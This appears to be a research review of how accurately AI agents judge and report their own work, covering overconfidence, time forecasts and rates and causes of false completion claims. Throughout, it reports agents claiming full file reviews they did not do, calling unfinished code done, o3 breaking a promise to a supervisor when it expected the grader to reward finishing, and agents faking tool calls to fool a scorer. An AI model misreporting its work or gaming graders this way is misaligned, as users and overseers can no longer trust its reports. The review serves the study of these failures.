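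Gemini was an extreme case. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 of the 20 sketches, about as many as people did, and Anthropic's Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the other chatbots. The researchers collected their data over two years as the companies updated their chatbots, so the overconfidence wasn't confined to a single version. But the chatbots were answering short questions, and agents that can look at files and error messages have more information to judge from.

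People don't always become more realistic after finishing, either. Panko's students thought their spreadsheet was less likely to contain an error after building it than before. People may have done better in the sketch task partly because someone who can't recognize a drawing usually knows it at once, whereas a wrong formula produces a number that looks like any other.

The chatbots' disadvantage was also limited to judging their overall score. According to Barkan and colleagues, the same experiment found that chatbots were typically at least as good as people at giving higher confidence to the answers they got right.

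### Estimating time

AI agents tend to overestimate how long their own work will take, whereas people tend to underestimate it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three newer models to forecast how long they would need for 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to research projects. They then timed the agents in separate runs without a time limit.

| Model | Median forecast | Median time taken | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
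|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |

With a typical error of 2.6 times, a ten-minute task might get a forecast of 26 minutes, or just under four. Fable's median forecast was close to its median time, but that doesn't help much when planning around a single task.

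The agents did expect long tasks to take longer. To measure this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the forecast $\hat{T}$ to the actual time $T$:

$$\log \hat{T} = \alpha + \beta \log T + \varepsilon.$$

If $\beta$ is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long, and if $\beta$ is 0, the forecast is the same however long the task takes. The estimate was 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra, so when a task took ten times as long, the forecast was about 8 times as long for Fable and Sol and about 13 times as long for Astra.

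Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did much worse in an earlier experiment, in which agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Both usually predicted about 90 minutes regardless of the program, with $\beta$ at 0.24 and 0.19 respectively. Opus 4.8 looked fairly accurate because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5 looked very inaccurate because its runs averaged 17.5 minutes. The newer models may be better forecasters, but the later tasks also varied far more, which makes long and short ones easier to tell apart.

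The long forecasts may come from models having learned about durations from text about human work. But the models don't simply repeat human figures. Fable 5 predicted that rebuilding LuaJIT, a system for running programs written in the language Lua, would take it eight hours and would take a skilled professional 4,000 hours.

The agents were much better at saying how long a finished task had taken, mainly because they could read the answer in their records, which are full of file dates and messages such as "Finished in 2.34s". When Sol could see its record of 23 finished runs, its typical error was a factor of 1.07, or about four minutes in an hour. Without the time cues and its hidden reasoning, Sol's error grew to a factor of 5.4, while Fable's and Astra's grew to about 2.6. Short exam questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra, and without them all three models were off by a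 factor of 2.0 or less.

A clock also helps an agent work for a set time. When a user asked for a particular duration, Astra finished within 5% of it in 63% of runs, although it was poor at forecasting how long it needed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 longer runs that Astra had ended on time. In 14 of them, it had apparently finished early and then put itself to sleep until the time was up, and in another 24 it was re-checking earlier work. An agent's statement that it worked on a task for an hour is therefore weak evidence that the task needed an hour or that the agent spent the whole hour working on it.

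### Are more capable models better calibrated?

A model can become less overconfident without getting better at judging its work. Suppose a model gives every task a 75% chance of success and solves 35% of them. Its successor gives the same estimate but solves 75%, so overconfidence falls from 40 points to zero. On harder tasks, the successor's overconfidence will return. To show that judgement has improved, researchers also need to find better discrimination between the tasks a model solves and those it fails, or compare models on tasks that are equally hard for each of them.

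Barkan and colleagues found some evidence that Anthropic's more capable models are better at predicting their own success. They asked models from three families to predict whether they would succeed on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. The models had to answer without hidden reasoning so that they couldn't solve the tasks first. Every model was overconfident, but overconfidence fell steadily as Claude models became more capable. Their AUROC, which measures how well predictions separate successes from failures, also seemed to improve. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the GPT and Llama models, but those two families showed no trend in either measure. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, models that solved more were usually no better at telling their successes from their failures, and models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the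 rest.

Agents' ratings of their own work are similarly hard to interpret. In the program-rebuilding experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to score their work from 0 to 100 before stopping. Both models' scores averaged 20 points too high and were only weakly related to how many tests the program passed. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, still overrated its work, but Opus 5 usually underrated its own, often by more than ten points.

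Opus 5 passed 96.8% of the tests on average, so it could overestimate its score only slightly. People also tend to be underconfident on easy tasks, which is part of the hard-easy effect. The two models were also asked different questions. Opus 4.8 had to estimate its score from its "own sense of effort", while Opus 5 was asked afterwards how well it had done, which may have suggested that something was wrong.

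Kaddour's and Barkan's experiments predate Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and *AgentTime* compared those models' forecasts of time, not of success. These studies therefore can't establish whether the two models would estimate their chance of success on a programming task more accurately than earlier models. Testing this will require harder tasks as models improve, because a model that solves 95 out of 100 tasks leaves only five failures for checking whether it predicted them.

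## How often do AI agents report unfinished work as finished?

Developers usually decide whether to accept an agent's work by reading the report it writes at the end. Few ask it for a probability of success. Published rates of false or misleading reports range from about 15% to 80%, and much of that variation comes from studies using different denominators.

### What each rate is a share of

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, fails 20 and reports 9 of those failures as completed. It has given a false report on 9% of its tasks but on 45% of its failures. The 45% measures how honest the agent is when it fails, but a developer who has just read "done" needs to know how often completion claims are false. If the agent also reports its 80 successes as done, 9 of its 89 completion claims are false, or about 10%.

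More generally, let $f$ be the share of tasks that fail and $r$ the share of failures that the agent reports as completed. If it says "done" after every success, the share of false completion claims is

$$\frac{fr}{fr + (1-f)}.$$

If $r$ is 45% and a tenth of the tasks fail, about 5% of the claims are false. If 65% fail, as they did for GPT-5.2-Codex in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, 46% are false. The agent admits the same share of its failures in both cases, but the second developer has much less reason to trust its reports.

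*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted false reports among failed tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counted them among reviews in which the agent had skipped at least one file. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled reports whether or not the work had succeeded. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from problems that developers complained about, and *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) started from the final reports of agents that had to build or improve another agent.

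| Study | Denominator | Models or tools | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, customer service | Failed tasks (393 airline, 895 retail) | Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 45% and 47% |
| Advani, personal apps | 1,879 failed tasks with a stated outcome | Four older models, including GPT-4o | 75.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | 774 reviews that left a file unread | Twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4% |
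| Yang and colleagues | 435 work reports | Coding agents in real use, mostly Claude models | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 problems that developers raised | Cursor, Claude Code and other coding tools | 22.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 61 final reports | Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.8% |

The studies also differ in what counts as a fault, so an agent with a higher rate isn't necessarily less honest. Advani counts only failed tasks that the agent reported as successes. Smyth and colleagues count reports that deny or don't mention that the agent left some of the reading undone, even if its conclusions are right. In Yang and colleagues' sample, a single wrong number counts as a fault.

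### Failed tasks reported as done

Advani took 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which agents do tasks such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. After each conversation, a program compares the final database with the expected one.

Advani labeled the 1,730 failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. Phrases like "successfully" or "all set" marked a claim of completion, and phrases like "I cannot" marked an admission. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous, and they made up 17% of the airline failures and 24% of the retail ones. If all of these were false successes, the false-success rates would be 62% for airline and 71% for retail.

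The labels can also be too harsh. An agent that truthfully reports a refund but forgets to cancel a second flight has failed the task, and a phrase search would label its message a false success. In a manual check of 200 labelled failures, the human verdict matched the label in 91.5% of cases, so such mislabelling is probably uncommon.

Across all three types of customer service, Advani found 616 false successes. They make up 36% of failures but only 6% of all runs, because most runs succeeded. If every successful run also ended with a completion claim, about 7% of the claims were false. The overall figure is low partly because only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks were false successes. The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

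The 75.8% comes from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, such as those for payments, shopping and music. The agent writes "success" or "fail" in a database field when it stops, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with an entry, the agent wrote "success" in 1,425.

This rate applies to a narrow group. Advani excluded two agent designs that write "success" every time they finish, because their entries are uninformative. He also excluded 3,120 runs that ended without an entry. The agents made no claim in those runs, so including the failed ones would lower the rate. The models are also old, and include GPT-4o and Llama 3.

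Agents that failed at a task falsely claimed success 88% of the time at the lowest of three difficulty levels and 70% of the time at the highest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure, so many of those that claimed success seem to have stopped early.

### File reviews with unread files

A failed task doesn't show whether the agent knew it had failed. Smyth and colleagues avoided this problem by checking what agents claimed about their own actions. In their test, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The five jobs include a security audit of a billing service, a decision on whether to release a payments program, and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The folders hold between 100 and 519 files. The largest would fill 76% of the smallest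 context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the main commercial models tested, so none of these models had to skip files for lack of room.

Smyth and colleagues used the agent's trajectory to measure which files it had read. For each file, they listed the lines that appear in no other file. They counted the file as read if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools. This standard is generous, since a search that prints one such line from a long file counts as reading the whole file.

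Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code. This left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread. In only 19.3% of runs did the agent read every line that could be checked.

An LLM judge then compared each brief and final message with the list of unread files. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the unread files. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading, for a total of 80.4%. Silence counts as misleading because the instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review. In the remaining 19.6%, the agent admitted that the review was incomplete.

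The results for six of the models, from 100 runs each, were as follows.

| Model | Left a file unread | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |

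Counting both explicit false claims and failing to say that a review was incomplete, Grok 4.6 misled the reader in 76% of its incomplete reviews, about as often as Fable 5 (75%), although it made explicit false claims far less often than the other models. Opus 5 had the lowest combined rate of all twelve models, at 59%, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest, at 96%. Agents that had seen less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had seen nearly all of it, so overlooking one or two files doesn't explain all the false claims.

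#### Planted defects

An unread file does no harm if it contains nothing important. To find out what the agents missed, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm whose response is disabled or a backup job that fails but reports success. They first confirmed that a model given only the relevant files would report each defect, and that it reported nothing when they repaired the defect or withheld one of the files needed to see it.

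| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 58% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 77% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. They missed more because they left files unread, since agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence had appeared in their tool output and 2% of the others. The 1.8 ratio combines five jobs of unequal difficulty, which may widen or narrow the gap.

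Agents that admitted they had not checked every file missed the most defects, but their readers knew that somebody still had to check the rest. A reader who believes the agent checked everything has no reason to look for a missed defect, such as a disabled alarm.

A model can also open a file without checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof and reported that it had checked it line by line. OverclaimBench would record those runs as complete reviews.

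#### Subagents

An agent can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which it starts and directs. Smyth and colleagues required delegation in 600 runs and prohibited it in another 600, using six Claude and GPT models. They counted everything the subagents read as read by the main agent.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that left a file unread | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
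| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Subagents made the reviews better, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. A user who receives one report is still less likely to be misled, because far fewer reviews are incomplete. The rise came from the Claude models, as nearly all incomplete reviews by the GPT models were misleading with or without subagents. It may also overstate how much less candid the reporting became. The reviews that stay incomplete with subagents could be those with small gaps that the main agent has trouble noticing, and Opus 5 had only six such incomplete reviews.

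#### How far the rate generalizes

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to agents' work in general. They designed the tasks to require thorough reading, with large nested folders and defects spread over several files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also used Claude Opus as the test subject for most of this design work, which may have biased the results against it or other Claude models.

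The 67.9% figure therefore mostly reflects how tedious the jobs were. This objection applies less to the 80.4% figure, because it describes what agents wrote after skipping something. But that figure varied a lot between the five jobs, and nobody has measured it on an ordinary mix of work.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues studied SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers agreed to share from public software projects. They sampled 500 sessions and took one work report from each session that had one, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher checked the claims in every report against the preceding conversation and tool records, and a second verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established, but a missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

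At least one claim was unfaithful in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those reports contained two or more unfaithful claims. Accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues publish for their automatic detector imply that around one in five of the claims they could settle was unfaithful. Reports averaged nearly six claims that could be settled, so errors scattered at random would have affected most reports. They affected little more than a third, so the errors cluster, and a reader who finds one has reason to check the rest of that report.

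Yang and colleagues don't present 37.24% as the rate for all of SWE-chat, because their sampling made some reports more likely to be selected than others. The figure is too low to the extent that some claims couldn't be settled from the records. It also includes sound work that the agent described wrongly, so it doesn't measure how often work was unfinished.

#### Kinds of unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues classified agents' errors using a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected. The shares below add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

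| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reports that all changes are in place, but part of the page still has the old text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending items when the folder holds 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blames one audio component for a silent recording without isolating it as the cause |
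| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent cites a health check of the old version as proof that the new one works |

Overstated success takes three forms. In 110 claims, the agent had left out a required part of the work. In 71, it promised that its code would work in a situation the code didn't handle. In 56, it treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it belonged to, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

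Only 13 claims in this set misstated what the agent had done or when. Usually, the agent had made a real edit or run a real test but drew too broad a conclusion from it. The proportions may differ among claims that nobody challenged, since users are more likely to notice a missing feature than a wrong explanation.

#### Two cases

In one session, an agent had to bring a pull request (a contributor's proposed changes) up to date. The pull request drew on a branch, or separate line of changes, in the contributor's own copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main project, so the pull request hadn't changed.

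The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried again under the branch name it expected, which had no effect, and then discovered that it was working in the wrong repository. It connected to the contributor's copy, pushed the changes there and confirmed that the pull request could be merged. The 225 tests could not have exposed the mistake because they checked the code, not where the agent had pushed it.

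In another session, the agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but the result the agent relied on showed an older version. Later checks found that the old program was still running and the build containing the fix hadn't started.

#### The cost of putting errors right

Yang and colleagues traced what happened after the disputed report in 286 cases.

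| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the user | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls by the agent | 35 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded minutes of agent activity | 12.7 | 5.6 | 32.3 |

The typical case takes little time, but a minority of long ones raises the averages. The times include the agent's responses and tool use, but not the time people spent reading, testing and working out what was wrong. They also include finishing or repairing the work, some of which the agent would have had to do anyway. The time added by the false report alone could therefore be more or less than 12.7 minutes.

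Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was surely about software that didn't work rather than about the false report. The figures also cover only errors that somebody caught, so they leave out any harm to people who later relied on a false report that went unnoticed.

#### Problems that developers raised

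Tang and colleagues studied a broader sample of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. Of 16,118 such episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as an agent saying an upload or deployment had succeeded when the next message showed it hadn't.

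That is about 3,640 episodes, which would affect at most 18% of sessions even if each occurred in a different session. This is a poor guide to how often agents misreport, because it leaves out problems that developers fixed without objecting or never noticed. The study is also not fully independent of Yang and colleagues' findings, because it includes SWE-chat sessions and they drew the cases they classified from SWE-chat's annotations.

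Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message, while the share of problem episodes involving inaccurate self-reporting rose. The larger share therefore doesn't mean agents misreported more often. When Tang and colleagues separated agents inside code editors from agents run from a command line, the rise was not statistically significant in either group. Inaccurate self-reporting was more common among command-line episodes (27%) than editor episodes (20%), and command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months, which could account for part of the overall rise.

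### Agents that build other agents

Wang and colleagues gave coding agents the longer job of building, extending or improving another AI agent, such as one that translates scientific papers while keeping their layout. The coding agent could try its work on a few example cases. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on cases the coding agent had never seen.

Agents built from scratch averaged just 11.2 points out of 100. But when Wang and colleagues compared the builders' final reports with the builders' own records, they found unsupported claims of completion in only 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones.

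These findings are compatible because a builder can be wrong without contradicting its records. In eleven runs, the new agent scored at least 90 on its last trial with the example cases and then averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. A builder that reported success after such a trial would have had evidence for it, but the report would still be a false success by the standard of the unseen cases. Studies limited to overclaims will miss such reports, which may be the more common problem when the work is hard and the tests are few.

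All nine contradicted reports were claims of completion. No admission of partial failure was contradicted, so an admission seems safer to believe than a claim of success. Part of this difference is to be expected, because an admission could be wrong only if the work was better than the builder thought, and little of the work was good.

The agents that the builders extended sometimes misreported their own work too. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an extended agent, the agent reported outcomes that conflicted with its logs or saved data. One agent was meant to document the effects of code changes, but in every test it left four of its five required sections empty and declared the job complete. Someone who commissions an agent this way may need to check both the builder's reports and the extended agent's.

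### What system cards report

AI companies have begun to measure the problem themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. They also quote Anthropic admitting that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

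Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives figures from the card for Fable 5. Anthropic asked its models to summarize a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. These figures are second-hand, but *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, also describes a clear improvement in that model's honesty as an agent.

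The improvement from 65% to under 5% seems at odds with OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 misled the reader in 75% of its incomplete reviews. A difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap. A failed test leaves an error message in the record, so a model that summarizes the session only has to repeat it. An unopened file leaves no such message, so to report it the agent has to compare the files it was given with the files it read and notice which are missing.

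## Why do AI agents claim more than they did?

Some AI agents that skip part of a job say so in their reports, but others claim to have finished. Researchers have proposed four explanations for these false claims. Training may have rewarded reports that looked successful. The model may never have been trained on a task where the work done differed from the work reported. It may treat a partial check as proof that everything works. Or it may have been trained on short tasks and learned to stop early.

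Several of these could be true of the same agent, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What the agent leaves undone | Its answer if a user asks whether it finished | Effect of believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for apparent success | Parts that a grader is unlikely to check | Admits the gap if a false answer would be easy to catch | Fewer false claims |
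| Doing and reporting never came apart | Parts harder than its training tasks | Probably admits the gap | Little change |
| Misread evidence | Parts that its checks didn't cover | Repeats the false claim | Little change |
| Early stopping | Whatever comes last | Admits the gap | Little change |

### A grader that sees only the report

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, a set of tests or another language model.

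Suppose an agent has to review 100 files and reads 60 in every attempt. The grader sees only the final report and scores it by how much of the job it appears to cover. An honest report scores 0.6, while a report that claims all 100 files scores 1, or 0 if the grader detects the false claim. If the grader detects one false report in ten, false reports average 0.9.

Say the agent starts out mostly honest and writes eight honest reports and two false ones. The average score is 0.66, so the false reports are 0.24 above average and the honest ones 0.06 below. Training therefore makes false reports more common. If $c$ is the chance of catching a false report and $h$ is the score for an honest partial one, the false report pays better whenever

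$$1 - c > h.$$

This grader would have to catch more than 40% of false reports for honest reports to score higher on average. An agent that read all 100 files would still score 1, so a false report helps only when finishing is difficult or slow. Smyth and colleagues point out that METR found cheating concentrated on its hardest tasks. That fits this explanation, although others also predict more trouble on hard tasks.

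OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for its model o3, which made false claims about its own actions. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI's explanation deserves some weight because the company can see training data that outsiders can't, but it isn't experimental evidence.

There is also evidence that graders can be fooled this way. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judging model without making the predictions more accurate. But confidence alone doesn't fool every grader. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fixed persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

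Ryan Greenblatt calls the resulting behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), which draws mainly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed trivially. In its report, it called this an "additive approach". When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

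In Greenblatt's experience, agents are most likely to skip tricky parts of a job when it isn't immediately obvious whether those parts have been done. The reward explanation predicts this, whereas an agent that simply stopped early would leave out whatever came last. But Greenblatt often gives agents very difficult jobs that are hard to check, so most users probably see less of this behaviour. He also describes his views on its causes as guesses.

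### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test would change what a model expects the grader to reward without changing the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of o3 saved early and late in its reinforcement learning that had no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

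Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke that promise. Each figure is based on about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

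The late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, even when that went against the supposed wishes of the company's leadership. Its rate barely changed after documents described a grader that rewards finishing, as if it had already expected such a grader.

The late version also responded more strongly than the early one in a test where the agent could falsify regulatory reports. When the documents covered only coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little, so the late version wasn't simply better at absorbing documents.

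This is the strongest evidence for the reward explanation, because the other three explanations give little reason to expect such a large effect. But breaking a promise isn't the same as misreporting work, and the documents described situations much like the test. The experiment shows that a model's honesty can come to depend on the reward it expects. We can't infer from it how many false reports by released models, which do get safety training, have this cause.

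### When doing and reporting never came apart

Højmark and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) cites the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

An agent could learn to report success in the same way. If its training tasks were easy enough that it always did the work it reported, it would have scored the same whether it learned to finish the job and say so or only to end by saying that the job is finished. The difference would appear only on a job it didn't finish. Smyth and colleagues offer this as an alternative to the reward explanation. A more careful grader wouldn't have helped, because there would have been no false reports to catch.

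Greenblatt found that agents, when asked, typically admit at once that they haven't followed all the instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of this explanation, that the model can't tell what it has done from what it has reported. But a direct question also hints that something is wrong. Greenblatt mentions a model that, when he asked it to look for issues, kept asking where the issue was although there wasn't one. Researchers would need to ask the same question after finished jobs too, and count how often the agent wrongly says it hasn't followed all the instructions.

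A weaker version is more plausible. The model may be able to tell the difference when asked but never have learned that its final report should depend on it. The o3 experiment is evidence against this being the full explanation for that model, since beliefs about the grader made so much difference. For other models, it would help to know how often their training tasks ended in failure, which outsiders usually can't find out.

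### Partial checks taken as proof

Some false reports look like ordinary mistakes. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, a user complained that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and said they would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. But the code threw away every instruction because each began with a comment, so the user got the same errors. The agent found the fault only after the user challenged it.

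Agents in that study sometimes overstated their success after making genuine edits and passing checks, so misreading evidence probably causes some false reports, though it isn't clear how many. Misreading might also explain why some models approved a faulty proof after restating it correctly. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the models may reconstruct a familiar argument instead of checking the one they were given.

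Misreading doesn't explain why an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, because the agent has no evidence about that file to misread. More capable models should also misread less often, but within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that capability affected how often incomplete reviews were misleading. They compared only three models in each family, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

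Greenblatt describes an agent that ran a script to set up some new computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. When he discovered the problem and asked about it, the agent knew that the script had failed, which suggests that it had not misread the errors.

### Stopping early

Agents also stop before the work is finished. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which training on short tasks led agents to stop early even when they could have continued. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window of 200,000 tokens (small pieces of text). Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens and tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. He suspects that training penalized long runs, or counted runs that went over the limit as failures.

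This explains the unfinished work but not the false report, since an agent that stops early can still say what it left out. In the experiment with subagents, requiring agents to delegate left fewer reviews incomplete, but agents were no more candid about the ones they didn't finish. Training on longer tasks might therefore leave fewer jobs unfinished without making agents much more honest about the ones they still don't finish.

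### Training models to admit failure

After diagnosing o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, according to Smyth and colleagues. Any claim of success on such a task is false, so the grader doesn't have to investigate. The method would help whether earlier graders had rewarded false claims or had never encountered any, so we couldn't infer from its success which explanation was right.

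In the example of the 100 files, suppose that a share $s$ of the tasks on which the agent gets stuck are impossible ones, and that it can't tell which. On those, admitting failure scores 1 and claiming success scores 0. On the others, the scores are 0.6 and 0.9 as before. Admitting the gap pays better when

$$0.6(1-s) + s > 0.9(1-s),$$

which happens once $s$ exceeds about 23%. But if the agent can recognize the impossible tasks, perhaps because a tool is broken, it can learn to admit failure on those and go on making false claims elsewhere.

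The GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI introduced this remedy, and they still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, the set of file-review tasks. This doesn't show that the remedy had no effect, because nobody tested a version of GPT-5.6 trained without it. The 93.6% includes reports that didn't mention the gap, while the models explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the incomplete reviews. Without the remedy, that smaller share could have been far higher, even though the total could hardly have been much higher.

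The benchmark also differs in that all its reviews were feasible, and the agents skipped files even though no tool failed. Honesty learned on impossible tasks may not carry over to tedious ones. Smyth and colleagues cite a study in which standard safety training stopped misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not in tests of agents.

Other evidence suggests that this kind of training helps somewhat. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents tasks that depended on a file they couldn't download. GPT-5 behaved much better than most models on two such tasks. According to the paper, OpenAI's measures against deception probably explain the difference. Even so, GPT-5 often created a substitute for the missing file.

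OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresents the completion of its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI got this figure by having the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. Both models came after the remedy for o3, so the improvement doesn't show what that remedy achieved. To find out, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model, one with the impossible tasks and one without, and test both on impossible tasks and on long but feasible ones.

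OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents another method, still at an early stage, in which a model learns to write a separate "confession" after its main answer, reporting any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. The researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), explain that they reward the confession only for honesty and let the model keep whatever reward its main answer earned. In the file example, an agent could claim all 100 files, collect its reward of 0.9, and then admit the truth without losing any of that reward.

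VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* reports that researchers found models significantly more likely to admit misbehaviour in the confession than in the main answer. This fits the reward explanation, since the models evidently had information they left out of the main answer. The result may also just show that asking directly works. A confession can't reveal a mistake the model hasn't noticed, and a user who reads only the main answer is still misled.

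### Is "lying" the right word?

Lying usually means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive someone, and a few cases seem to fit. The late version of o3 wrote in its reasoning, before breaking its promise, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." Højmark and colleagues chose that example for its clarity, so it isn't typical. OpenAI also describes GPT-5.6 Sol changing a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, "even though it knew it had not".

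Smyth and colleagues mention a more extreme case from METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that expected a scorer to read their records tried ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Such fakes are hard to explain as the result of an agent misreading its record.

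The argument against using the word is that most false reports come with no such evidence of intent. Even the statement that GPT-5.6 Sol "knew" comes from an automated monitor's summary. In tests with broken tools or impossible coding tasks, OpenAI found that the model's reasoning often identified the problem and sometimes included a plan to disclose it, yet the final answer could still present unverified work as finished. Reasoning like this doesn't show a decision to deceive.

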